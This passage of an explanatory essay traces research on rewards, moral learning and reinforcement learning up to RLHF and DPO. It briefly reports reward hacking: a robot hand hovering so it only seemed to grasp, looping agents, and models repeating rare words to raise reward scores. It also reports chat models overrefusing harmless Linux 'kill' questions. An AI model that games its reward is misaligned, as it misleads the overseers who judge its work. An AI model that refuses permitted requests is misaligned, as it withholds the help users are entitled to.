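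Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, then separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They still concluded that rewards are not harmful in general, and subtitled their paper "The Myth Continues". But they found harm on interesting tasks when the rewards were tangible, promised beforehand and only loosely tied to how well people did. They also found that rewards increased later interest in dull tasks. These results were closer to those of Deci and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. In studies that used both kinds of task, Deci and colleagues had found a *d* of −0.68 for interesting tasks and 0.18 for dull ones, though the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

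Cameron's and Deci's groups still disagreed about rewards for doing well. Cameron and colleagues found that these rewards left interest unchanged or raised it. Deci and colleagues found harm, which was by far the greatest (*d* = −0.88) in six studies where some people got less than the full reward, as usually happens outside the laboratory. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) suspected that the new analysis contained the same kinds of error as the earlier ones. Lehtivuori's figures for behavior support Deci, although people who had earned rewards for doing well reported slightly more interest than others. In workplaces, Lehtivuori found practically no correlation between performance pay and interest in the job.

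It is unclear how far these findings apply to values. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes that nearly all of these experiments measured persistence at simple tasks. The effect may also depend on the learner. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports that a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities found an average effect no different from zero.

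However, the adult rewarded helping with cubes under conditions where both camps find that rewards do harm. The children already liked to help, and the adult offered a tangible reward beforehand for any help, however well or badly done. Warneken and Tomasello had deliberately kept only children who helped readily, and they allow that rewards might do some good for children with little inclination to help. The experiments therefore show that rewards can weaken a disposition children already have, but they provide little evidence on whether rewards can create one.

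Praise is also feedback, but it did no such damage. Ulber and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Joan Grusec and Erica Redler in which children gave more of their winnings to the poor if an adult had earlier praised them for giving or for being helpful people. But people can take much the same approval differently depending on how it is given. Across five studies that compared styles of praise, Deci and colleagues found that praise raised interest when it conveyed how well people had done (*d* = 0.66) and lowered it when it was used to press them to behave as someone wanted (*d* = −0.44).

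### Discipline with reasons

Parents also explain. The psychologist Martin Hoffman divided discipline into power assertion, such as punishment, threats and taking away privileges; withdrawal of love; and induction, which means pointing out how the child's behavior affects someone else, as in "If you push him, he'll fall and cry." Turing would have called induction an unemotional channel, though Hoffman thought it worked because of the emotion it aroused.

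In *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein asked several hundred seventh-graders, and many of their parents, about discipline at home. They measured guilt by having the children finish a story about someone who had done wrong, and consideration for others by asking classmates who showed it. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers often used induction generally scored higher on moral development, and those whose mothers relied on power assertion scored lower. Love withdrawal made little consistent difference. The researchers found few such relationships among working-class children.

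Hoffman's explanation, set out most fully in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), starts from the idea that a parent has to put some pressure on a child to get its attention. Too much makes the child angry or afraid, and it then thinks about what will happen to itself. A reason given at the right moment turns its attention to the victim, whose distress it can feel, and knowing that it caused the distress turns its sympathy into guilt. Later the child remembers the idea but forgets who supplied it, so the rule feels like its own. A child disciplined mainly by force connects the misdeed with the punisher, and so has less reason to behave when the punisher is away.

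The correlations fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Parents can reason with a child who is already considerate, while a defiant child may drive the same parents to threats, so the child's behavior could cause the discipline. Parents and children also share genes that may make both calm or both aggressive. Families that explain more may also differ in income, stress or affection, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Following families over time helps show whether the discipline or the behavior came first, but it doesn't rule out the effect of shared genes.

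In 1969, Ross Parke punished young boys with a buzzer for touching attractive toys, then left each boy alone with the toys and watched in secret. Boys who had also been told that the toys might break touched them less than boys who had only heard the buzzer. When boys were given this reason, the buzzer's timing and loudness also mattered less. Since Parke assigned the boys to their groups, temperament and genes can't explain the difference. But he measured only a few minutes of obedience about toys, which is much less than having a conscience.

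Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that no technique works the same way on every child. The child has to understand the message correctly and then accept it, and acceptance depends partly on the child's temperament and whether the demand seems fair. Their argument is probably right, and it agrees with the studies of praise, but it makes Hoffman's theory harder to test. Researchers have since compared giving reasons with giving only approval when training language models, where they can try each method on copies of the same model.

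### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The philosopher Susan Dwyer argued in *Moral Competence* (1999) that some of children's moral knowledge must be innate, much as Chomsky had argued about grammar. She started from experiments in which most preschool children said hitting would be wrong even at a school with no rule against it, but accepted that children at another school might sit wherever they like at story time. By about the age of three or four, then, children treat some rules as moral and others as conventions. Yet adults tell them off for breaking both kinds, often with the same "Don't do that", and seldom explain the difference.

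John Mikhail, a legal scholar, used harder cases to propose that people have an inborn moral grammar. In a large online survey that he and Marc Hauser published with colleagues in 2007, about 85% of people thought it permissible to turn a runaway train away from five people onto a track where it would kill one. Only 12% thought it permissible to save five by pushing a man in front of the train. Most could not give an adequate reason for the difference. Mikhail thought people unconsciously distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. Adults who can't state this principle can hardly have taught it to their children, and few children have ever received feedback on a case like it.

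The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied in *Is Morality Innate?* (2008) that children get better evidence than Dwyer supposed. When a child hits someone, adults tend to talk about the victim's pain or rights, and when a child breaks a convention, they talk about order and local custom. They also react to the two with different emotions. A child who notices these differences could learn to separate the two kinds of rule without any inborn moral knowledge. Prinz also pointed out that moral codes vary widely between societies. His reply is convincing on Dwyer's example, and it makes Hoffman's inductions part of the evidence children learn from. It explains the train result less well, although a general reluctance to attack people with one's own hands might account for much of that result without a moral grammar.

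Some researchers looked for an inborn moral sense in infants. A well-known 2007 experiment found that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* reports that a much larger attempt to repeat the experiment, with 567 babies in 37 laboratories, found no such preference. This weakens the case for an early moral sense, but Dwyer's argument doesn't depend on babies having one, because it is about what children know at three or four.

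### Inferring a rule from three reprimands

Shaun Nichols and colleagues gave a more exact reply in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They asked how people learn that a rule forbids doing something but not allowing it to happen. Most people think it is wrong to break a neighbor's window, but don't think they must prevent every broken window. Children are rarely told this distinction. Nichols and colleagues argued that a learner could infer it from which offenses people mention because, statistically, several examples that all fit a narrow rule are better evidence for that rule than for a wider one that also covers them.

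Take a made-up household rule about mud on the carpet. The narrow rule forbids bringing mud in, and there are four ways of doing that. The wide rule forbids those four and also eight ways of leaving mud that someone else brought in, which makes twelve. A child hears three reprimands, each for bringing mud in. If each reprimand is equally likely to concern any offense under the rule, the probability of these three is

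under the narrow rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64

under the wide rule: (1/12)³ = 1/1,728

The reprimands are therefore 27 times as probable under the narrow rule. A child who first thought the two rules equally likely should now give the narrow one a probability of 27/28, or about 96%. If the child first thought the wide rule ten times as likely, that probability should be 27/37, or about 73%, and it would take five such reprimands in total to reach 96%.

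Nichols and colleagues found that, in records of adults talking to children, nearly all the offenses mentioned were things someone had done. In their experiments, adults learning an unfamiliar rule usually inferred a narrow rule from examples of people doing something, and a wide one if the examples included people who had left something as it was.

The calculation depends heavily on how the reprimands arise. Suppose the parents scold only for what they see, and all they see is children walking in with muddy boots. They would then give the same three reprimands under either rule, and the child should learn nothing about which one is right. The child must also already have both rules in mind. A defender of Dwyer can say that this list of candidate rules, and the odds the child first gives them, are the sort of inborn structure she was arguing for.

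However, people can partly learn those odds. Adults in the 2016 experiments needed only one example of someone doing the forbidden thing to settle on a narrow rule, which looks like a bias they brought with them. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols (2017) first taught people three rules that forbade allowing something to happen, and these people were then more likely than others to read a new rule the same way. If three rules can shift adults' expectations, a childhood full of rules against doing things could have produced the original bias. That doesn't explain where children get the idea of a rule, or of doing as opposed to allowing, but those ideas are much less specific than a moral grammar.

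Nichols's learner also differs from Skinner's in treating reprimands as evidence about a rule, so it can learn as much from watching a brother get into trouble as from getting into trouble itself. Nichols's account answers the claim that experience is too poor to teach moral rules, but it doesn't show that reward and punishment teach them. Knowing a rule is also different from caring about it. In a 1988 study by Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian, most four-year-olds knew that stealing sweets was wrong, but most also expected the thief to feel happy about it.

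## How conditioning became reinforcement learning, 1951 to 2021

In the summer of 1951, Marvin Minsky, a graduate student in mathematics, built a machine that learned from rewards. In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, he says he had been working on a theory of reinforcement learning, based on Skinner's ideas, in which a random network of artificial neurons did the learning. The psychologist George Miller got a few thousand dollars from the Air Force to pay for the machine, and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, helped with the electronics.

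The machine, called SNARC, had 40 neurons and took up about as much room as a grand piano. *Machine, Learning, 1951* (Akst, 2019) explains how it worked. Each neuron had a knob that set the probability that an incoming signal would produce an outgoing one. When a neuron fired, it kept a trace of the firing for a few seconds, and a magnetic clutch engaged. The "rat" was a light moving through a maze. If it did well, an experimenter could press a button that made a chain pull on all 40 knobs. Only the knobs with an engaged clutch turned, so the reward made recently active neurons more likely to fire again.

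The clutch was a mechanical answer to what Minsky later called the credit-assignment problem, the problem of working out which of many decisions led to a success. SNARC gave credit to whatever had happened in the last few seconds. That is reasonable for a rat in a small maze, but a chess player may lose because of a move made an hour earlier. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, wrote his own tic-tac-toe learner as a student in the 1980s. He told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that from the start he was interested in how feedback at the end of a game could show what he should have done at the beginning.

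Few people worked on the problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when most researchers studied pattern recognition, in which a teacher supplies the right answers. One exception was Donald Michie in Britain, who built a tic-tac-toe player out of matchboxes. Each box stood for a position and held colored beads for the possible moves. Michie drew a bead to choose a move, and after the game he added beads to the boxes he had used or took some away, depending on the result. This method applies the law of effect, and it gives a blunder in a won game the same credit as the winning move.

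### Learning from surprise

A better method came out of research on Pavlovian conditioning. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a noise. He then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock, and finally tested the light alone. The rats showed little fear of it, although rats that had skipped the first stage readily learned to fear it. The light had come before the shock every time, so conditioning must require more than one event reliably preceding another. Apparently the rats learned nothing about the light because they could already predict the shock from the noise.

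Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule in 1972. Each cue has a strength *V*, and the animal's expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

Δ*V* = *a*(*R* − total *V*)

where *R* is the size of the shock or the food and *a* is the speed of learning. Bush and Mosteller's rule also closed a fixed fraction of a gap, but here all the cues share one gap. Let *R* be 1 and *a* be 0.2. If the noise has already reached a strength of 1, the light gains 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0. If both cues are new, each gains 0.2 on the first trial and 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 on the second, and each approaches 0.5.

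The rule also makes the odd prediction that cues can weaken even when a shock follows them every time. Suppose an experimenter trains a noise and a light separately until each has a strength of 1, and then presents them together, followed by a single shock. The animal expects 2 and gets 1, so both cues should become weaker. Rescorla had found such a decline in 1970. A theory in which every shock strengthens the preceding cues can't explain this result.

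Engineers already had an almost identical rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published in 1960 for training simple networks. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Rescorla pointed out the likeness in 1988. Both rules correct errors, so neither responds to an outcome the learner fully expected.

### Temporal-difference learning

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one moment, so it can't explain an experiment that Pavlov described. His assistant first taught a dog to salivate at a metronome by following the sound with food. He then showed the dog a black square before starting the metronome, this time without food. After ten such trials the dog salivated at the square, even though food had never followed it.

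Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton found a rule that covers such cases while working at the University of Massachusetts on the ideas of Harry Klopf. They recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that Klopf was disappointed that machine learning had become pattern recognition, and persuaded the Air Force to fund their program. He also rejected the common view that living things mainly try to stay in balance, because he thought intelligence was about maximizing something.

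In their rule, *V*(*s*) is the learner's prediction, in state *s*, of all the reward still to come. Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount *g*, a number between 0 and 1. Engineers call *V*(*s*) the value of the state, but it is only a forecast of reward and has nothing to do with values such as honesty. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s′* and receives a reward *r*, the prediction error is

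*δ* = *r* + *gV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

and *V*(*s*) changes by *aδ*. The first two terms are a fresh estimate of what *s* was worth, made one step later with slightly better information. The method is called temporal-difference learning because it learns from the difference between successive predictions.

Suppose a light always comes before a tone, and the tone before food worth 1. Let *g* be 0.9 and *a* be 0.5, and let both predictions start at 0. On the first run, the step from light to tone produces no error, since neither cue predicts anything yet. When the food arrives,

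*δ* = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so *V*(tone) becomes 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

On the second run, the step from light to tone gives

*δ* = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so *V*(light) becomes 0 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225

No food arrives between the light and the tone, but the expected reward rises, and the learner treats that rise much as it would treat a reward. With more runs, *V*(tone) approaches 1 and *V*(light) approaches 0.9. Turing had expected signs of the schoolmaster's anger to replace the cane as punishment, and this rule shows how that could happen.

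A learner that can forecast still needs a way to choose actions. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson paired a forecaster with a second learner that chose the actions, and had them balance a pole on a moving cart. The only outside feedback came when the pole fell or the cart ran off its track. The second learner used the forecaster's prediction errors as its feedback, so it could learn at once that a push had made things worse. Rothschild describes temporal-difference learning as a way of learning to act well by learning to predict.

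In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro combined the method with a neural network to play backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions. The program learned by playing against itself and eventually played better than the best humans. It could visit only a tiny fraction of the positions, so its success depended on how the network generalized to the rest, which the rewards did not determine.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

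At about the same time, Ranulfo Romo and Wolfram Schultz were recording from dopamine-releasing neurons in the brains of monkeys. They trained two monkeys to reach into a box for bits of apple, cookie or raisin. The neurons hardly responded to the movements, even though the death of such neurons causes Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement. When a monkey felt around in a covered box, many of the neurons fired as it first touched food, but not when it touched the bare wire that usually held the food. When the opening of a door signaled the food, the neurons gradually came to fire at the opening instead of at the food.

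The prediction error behaves in the same way. After training, the food in the earlier example produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. The error now occurs when the light appears, because nothing predicts the light. If the food doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz's laboratory found that the neurons fired below their usual rate at about the time an expected reward failed to arrive. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published this comparison in the journal *Science* in 1997.

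The match is convincing partly because Sutton and Barto had worked out the formula without knowing about these recordings. Recordings can't show that dopamine neurons cause learning, but a 2013 experiment by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues gives strong evidence that they do. Steinberg's team used a version of Kamin's design with a reward instead of a shock, and used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons just as the fully expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the new cue, which they would otherwise have ignored.

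Not every dopamine neuron fits the formula, and different groups respond differently, so the brain probably doesn't send one error signal to all its parts. The finding also doesn't explain where the reward in the formula comes from. Raisins reward a monkey because of its evolutionary history, and the prediction error explains only how the monkey learns what leads to raisins.

### Raising the probability of what worked

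Temporal-difference learning is about forecasts. The policy-gradient rule, which Ronald Williams published in a general form in 1992, changes the policy directly and is closer to Thorndike's law. After an action, each setting *θ* of the network changes by

Δ*θ* = *a* × (*r* − *b*) × (the slope of log *π* with respect to *θ*)

where *π* is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and *b* is a baseline, often the average reward so far. The slope shows how a small change in that setting would affect the log-probability of the action. If the reward is above the baseline, the rule makes the action more likely, and if it is below, less likely.

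In a simple example, a model can either admit ignorance or bluff, and it has one setting, *h*, its preference for admitting. The probability of an admission is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*h*)). With respect to *h*, the slope of log *p* is 1 − *p*, and the slope of log(1 − *p*), the log probability of a bluff, is −*p*. *p* starts at 0.1, so *h* starts at about −2.20. An admission gets a reward of 1 and a bluff gets 0, the baseline is the average reward of 0.1, and *a* is 1.

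If the model admits ignorance, *h* changes by (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81, and *p* rises to about 0.20.

If it bluffs, *h* changes by (0 − 0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.01, and *p* rises to about 0.101.

If we add 4 to both rewards and remove the baseline by setting *b* to 0, an admission raises *h* by 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, but a bluff lowers it by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so each bluff makes the worse answer more likely. The average change in *h* is the same with or without the baseline, since 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.4 both equal 0.09. The baseline therefore makes learning much less erratic without changing its average direction.

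A large network uses the same settings in many situations, so an update that makes one admission more likely also changes the model's answers to questions nobody has asked it. How those answers change depends on the network and what it has already learned. The reward is only a multiplier in the update formula.

The rule also has the problem Skinner had with the pigeon that wouldn't swipe at the ball. If *p* is 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the average change in *h* is about 900 times smaller.

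### Bonuses for progress

Skinner's remedy was shaping. Programmers tried something similar, which they called reward shaping, by adding bonuses for progress toward a goal. Skinner raised his standard as the bird improved, but a programmer's bonus usually stays the same, so the learner may keep collecting it instead of reaching the goal.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for moving toward the goal and didn't penalize it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles near its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

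A simplified version has three places, called Far, Near and Goal. Reaching Goal earns 10 and ends the ride, and the discount *g* is 0.99. If each step closer to Goal also earns a bonus of 1, a direct ride from Far to Goal is worth 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89. Going back and forth between Far and Near forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.25. Because this is more than the direct ride is worth, a better algorithm will more reliably go back and forth.

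Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found bonuses that avoid this. The designer gives each state a potential *P*(*s*), a rough guess at how promising it is, and sets the bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* at

*gP*(*s′*) − *P*(*s*)

A move to a better place earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. To see why this works, add up the discounted bonuses along any route that starts at *s*₀:

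[*gP*(*s*₁) − *P*(*s*₀)] + *g*[*gP*(*s*₂) − *P*(*s*₁)] + *g*²[*gP*(*s*₃) − *P*(*s*₂)] + …

The term *gP*(*s*₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term. Only −*P*(*s*₀) remains, provided the potential is 0 wherever the task ends. Every route from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. With potentials of 1 for Far, 2 for Near and 0 for Goal, the totals are:

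| Bonus | Riding to the goal | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.90 | 0 |
| 1 for each step closer | 11.89 | 50.25 |
| *gP*(*s′*) − *P*(*s*) | 8.90 | −1.00 |

The goal is ahead by 9.90 in the last row, just as it is without any bonus.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. The theorem also implies that infinitely many rewards share the same best policy, so an observer who sees only perfect behavior can't work out which reward produced it. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* raise this problem for programs that try to infer rewards from behavior.

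The theorem is about the best policy, which real learners seldom find. In a limited time, two safe bonuses can still lead a learner to different imperfect policies. Safe bonuses also preserve whatever the original reward favored, so if that reward favored bluffing, the shaped reward will too.

### Human judges

Writing a reward is hard when the designer can recognize good behavior but can't define it. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER system (2008) used a person's judgments in place of a written reward. The trainer watched a program play Tetris and signaled approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned to predict these reactions and chose the move with the best predicted reaction. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best earlier programs that practiced without a trainer.

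Unlike most reinforcement learning, TAMER did not add up the approval it expected over the rest of the game. Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who approves of a move has already considered where it leads. They later also found that trainers approve more often than they disapprove, so a learner that adds up future approval may collect the most by never finishing the task.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Mark Ho, Littman and colleagues studied how people teach in this way. Like the bicycle's bonus, people's feedback often let a learner collect more reward by repeating part of the task than by completing it. Ho and colleagues concluded that people use rewards and punishments to tell the learner what they want, and expect it to understand. If so, people expect a learner that is less like Skinner's pigeon and more like the one Nichols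 described, which treats a reprimand as evidence about a rule.

Lambert writes that the field of learning from human feedback began with the question of whether basic preference signals alone could solve hard problems, often problems of control. The best-known early test is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of video clips, a second or two long, of a simulated robot moving and asked which was better. A reward model learned to give each clip a score that would explain the choices. If two clips have total scores *A* and *B*, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

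*e*^*A* / (*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*)

Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, give a probability of about 0.73, as do scores of 12 and 11, because only the difference matters. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high scores, while people kept comparing new clips to train the reward model further.

Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons between two clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. When they instead spent two hours writing a reward by hand, the backflip looked less graceful. By Turing's way of counting, the 900 choices convey at most 900 bits. The robot learned the rest, including how its body moved, by practicing in a simulator. People judged less than 1% of what it did.

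The project that produced the backflip also had two informative failures. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on early behavior and then stopped updating it, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the judges as if it were grasping. The judges' choices were consistent with both grasping and appearing to grasp, and appearing to grasp was easier to learn.

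### What the field kept from Skinner

Reinforcement learning kept Skinner's central idea that consequences select behavior. It also kept his three-part description of an operant, with the cue, response and reinforcer becoming the state, action and reward. But the field dropped his rule against explaining behavior by what goes on inside the learner. Its algorithms have internal states and predictions, and some use a model of the world to work out the consequences of actions they haven't tried. A learner can build such a model without any reward, as Blodgett's rats seem to have done in their maze.

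Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson showed in 1981 why a psychologist might want such a model. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, took the lever away, and then made some of the rats ill after they ate pellets, until those rats refused to eat them. When they returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those rats pressed it less than the others from the beginning. Pressing had never led to illness, so its past consequences don't explain the difference. The rats seem to have combined their knowledge that the lever produced pellets with their knowledge that pellets were bad. Some psychologists dispute this explanation, but most accept it.

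The following year Adams trained some rats to press a lever until they had earned 100 pellets, and others until they had earned 500. After illness put the rats off the pellets, the first group pressed much less, but the second group kept pressing. More of the same reward had apparently turned a purposeful action into a habit. Both groups had pressed the lever while they still wanted the pellets, so the difference showed only once they stopped wanting them.

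Rothschild argues that modern AI vindicates part of the older tradition. The associationists, including Thorndike and Skinner, thought that one gradual process could explain very different kinds of learning, and a single method of correcting errors now trains networks for language, images and games. This doesn't support the case for reward alone, because most of Rothschild's examples involve a known target, such as the next word in a text, so the network has a teacher instead of a critic. Sutton said in 2025 that learning from labeled examples doesn't happen in nature. Rothschild replies that what an animal experiences next can serve as the label for its last prediction. If he is right, much of what animals learn comes from watching what happens and needs no reward.

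### "Reward is enough" and its critics

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), he and David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence, serve the maximization of reward. If a learner keeps finding ways to get more reward, they argued, it must eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. This is the boldest modern proposal related to the strong form of the feedback-alone claim.

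Their best evidence was AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program whose development Silver had led. It started with a random network and the rules of the game, played against itself, and reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without imitating human games. A nearly blank learner can therefore acquire remarkable abilities from reward. But the only goal in chess is to win, and a program can check perfectly whether a player has won.

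The paper's main illustration makes it hard to extend the claim from abilities to values. Silver and colleagues imagined a learner that earns a reward for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and build a company. They meant to show that almost any reward could produce intelligence in a rich enough world. If so, a pebble collector and a learner rewarded for kindness might develop much the same understanding of people, and we could infer little from it about how either would treat them.

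Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number hides conflicts between aims. A helpful but slightly misleading answer and an honest but less useful one may both score 5. A learner that receives only the total can't easily adjust if its designers later decide that honesty matters more. Silver and colleagues had acknowledged that a single reward could combine several aims, but someone must first choose how much weight to give each aim, and that is often the hard part.

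David Abel and colleagues, including Singh, Precup and Littman, proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward may depend only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot works in two buildings and must keep to the same side of the corridor in both. A reward that makes "always left" and "always right" both best must make the two sides equally good in each building. But then keeping left in one building and right in the other is just as good, which the designer wanted to rule out. Letting the robot remember which side it used before solves the problem, so the result limits only simple rewards. Still, ethics often demands consistency, such as treating like cases alike. Michael Bowling and colleagues later worked out which conditions a set of preferences must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold, and people's preferences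 may not always meet them.

Littman's doubts are more practical. He told Scallan that combining reinforcement learning with large neural networks has solved many problems in practice without making them better understood, and that the amount of data these systems need is "exhausting". He thinks the approach works well in mathematics, where a program can check a proof and return a reliable reward, but scales badly for something like a robot in a stranger's house. Silver and colleagues had promised nothing about how much experience a learner would need.

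## How much feedback changes a language model's values, 2017 to 2026

Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot had to learn its backflip almost from scratch. A language model starts feedback training after pretraining on a vast amount of human writing, so it is a much better test of the weak form of the feedback-alone claim. Researchers began training language models on human preferences in about 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT standardized the method in 2022.

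### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI took GPT-3, a pretrained model, and fine-tuned it on answers that hired labelers had written. Feedback training then went as follows:

1. The model gave several answers to the same question.
2. Labelers ranked the answers from best to worst.
3. A reward model learned to score answers so that the preferred ones came out higher, using the same formula as for the robot's video clips.
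4. The language model answered more questions, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more cautious relative of the policy-gradient rule, made high-scoring answers more likely.

Another AI model now often does the labeling instead of people. Lambert writes that in most of the popular comparison datasets, a leading model judges answers from other models.

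The last step of training takes far less computing than pretraining. For OpenAI's largest models, it took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Yet *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable settings) outperformed the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result can't be credited entirely to feedback, because the smaller model had also learned from the labelers' written answers.

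Reward models make mistakes, and a model that trains hard against one tends to find them. Lambert mentions models that repeated rare words because these happened to raise the score. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − *b* × average of log(*new*/*old*)

where *old* and *new* are the probabilities that an answer has under the starting model and the trained model, and *b* is the strength of the penalty. Both averages run over the answers that the trained model gives.

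### The best policy under the penalty

A little reasoning gives the policy that maximizes this quantity. If reward − *b* log(*new*/*old*) were higher for one answer than for another, the model could improve the total by moving some probability from the second answer to the first. At the optimum it must be equal for all answers, which means that

*new* is proportional to *old* × *e*^(*r*/*b*)

where *r* is the answer's reward. Suppose admissions of ignorance earn 1 more than all other answers, and the starting model gives them 1% of the time. The odds are 1 to 99. With *b* = 1, training multiplies them by *e*, or about 2.72, and the new probability is 2.72/101.72, or about 0.027. With *b* = 0.1, it multiplies them by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability rises to 0.996.

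| Probability at the start | Optimum at *b* = 1 | Optimum at *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | More than 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.996 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000027 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward advantage of 1 means that the reward model predicts people will prefer that answer to the alternative about 73% of the time. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer before training, then with *b* = 1 the trained model also gives the preferred answer about 73% of the time. With a weaker penalty, *b* = 0.1, it gives that answer almost every time.

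The formula also shows how much the starting model matters. An answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however large its reward. If two kinds of answer earn the same reward, the ratio between them doesn't change. Suppose the grader can't tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and the starting model gives three correct answers for every plausible wrong one. At the optimum, the trained model will still give three to one, even if both kinds have become far more common than all other answers.

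Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, solves the formula for the rewards under which a given policy would be best. Up to a constant, an answer's reward is *b* log(*new*/*old*). DPO uses this expression in place of the reward model's scores and adjusts the language model until the recorded choices become probable. Many developers with small budgets prefer DPO because it needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers during training.

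### Where training departs from the formula

The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training often stops well short of it. At *b* = 0.1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million should rise to about 2%. But if the model gives 100,000 answers during training, that answer will probably never appear and be rewarded.

The formula also treats each question separately, but a network uses the same settings for all of them. In 2023 some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, apparently because they had learned to refuse requests about violence. Lambert attributes these refusals to the developers' data and guidelines as well as the training method.

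Rewards can be wrong, and more training then makes the problem worse. In a 2022 experiment, researchers at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, but used only one of the two to train the language model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that reward model's scores no longer carried over to the other's. Pretraining also affects *r* as well as *old*, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama have systematically different values from those built on Google's Gemma, even when both learn from the same preference data.

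DPO trains a model only to widen the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. This often makes both answers less likely, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Lambert says the practical effect of this is not well understood.

Some developers drop the penalty. The Allen Institute for AI did so in the reinforcement learning stage of its Olmo 3 models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). With *b* = 0 the formula no longer applies, and the optimum is to give only the highest-scoring answers. The starting model then affects the result through which answers it happens to produce and how early training stops.

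### Sixty thousand bits

Turing put an upper limit of roughly one bit on what each reward or punishment can convey, and a choice between two answers also conveys at most one bit. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models acquire opinions, used a version of UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, with 60,908 pairs of answers. The choices between those answers convey at most 60,908 bits, or about 7.6 kilobytes, roughly the size of a three-page letter.

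Meta pretrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even if each token carried only one bit of information, the total would be about 250 million times the information in UltraFeedback's choices. The model can't store it all, because 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each hold only 128 billion bits. That is still two million times the information in UltraFeedback's choices.

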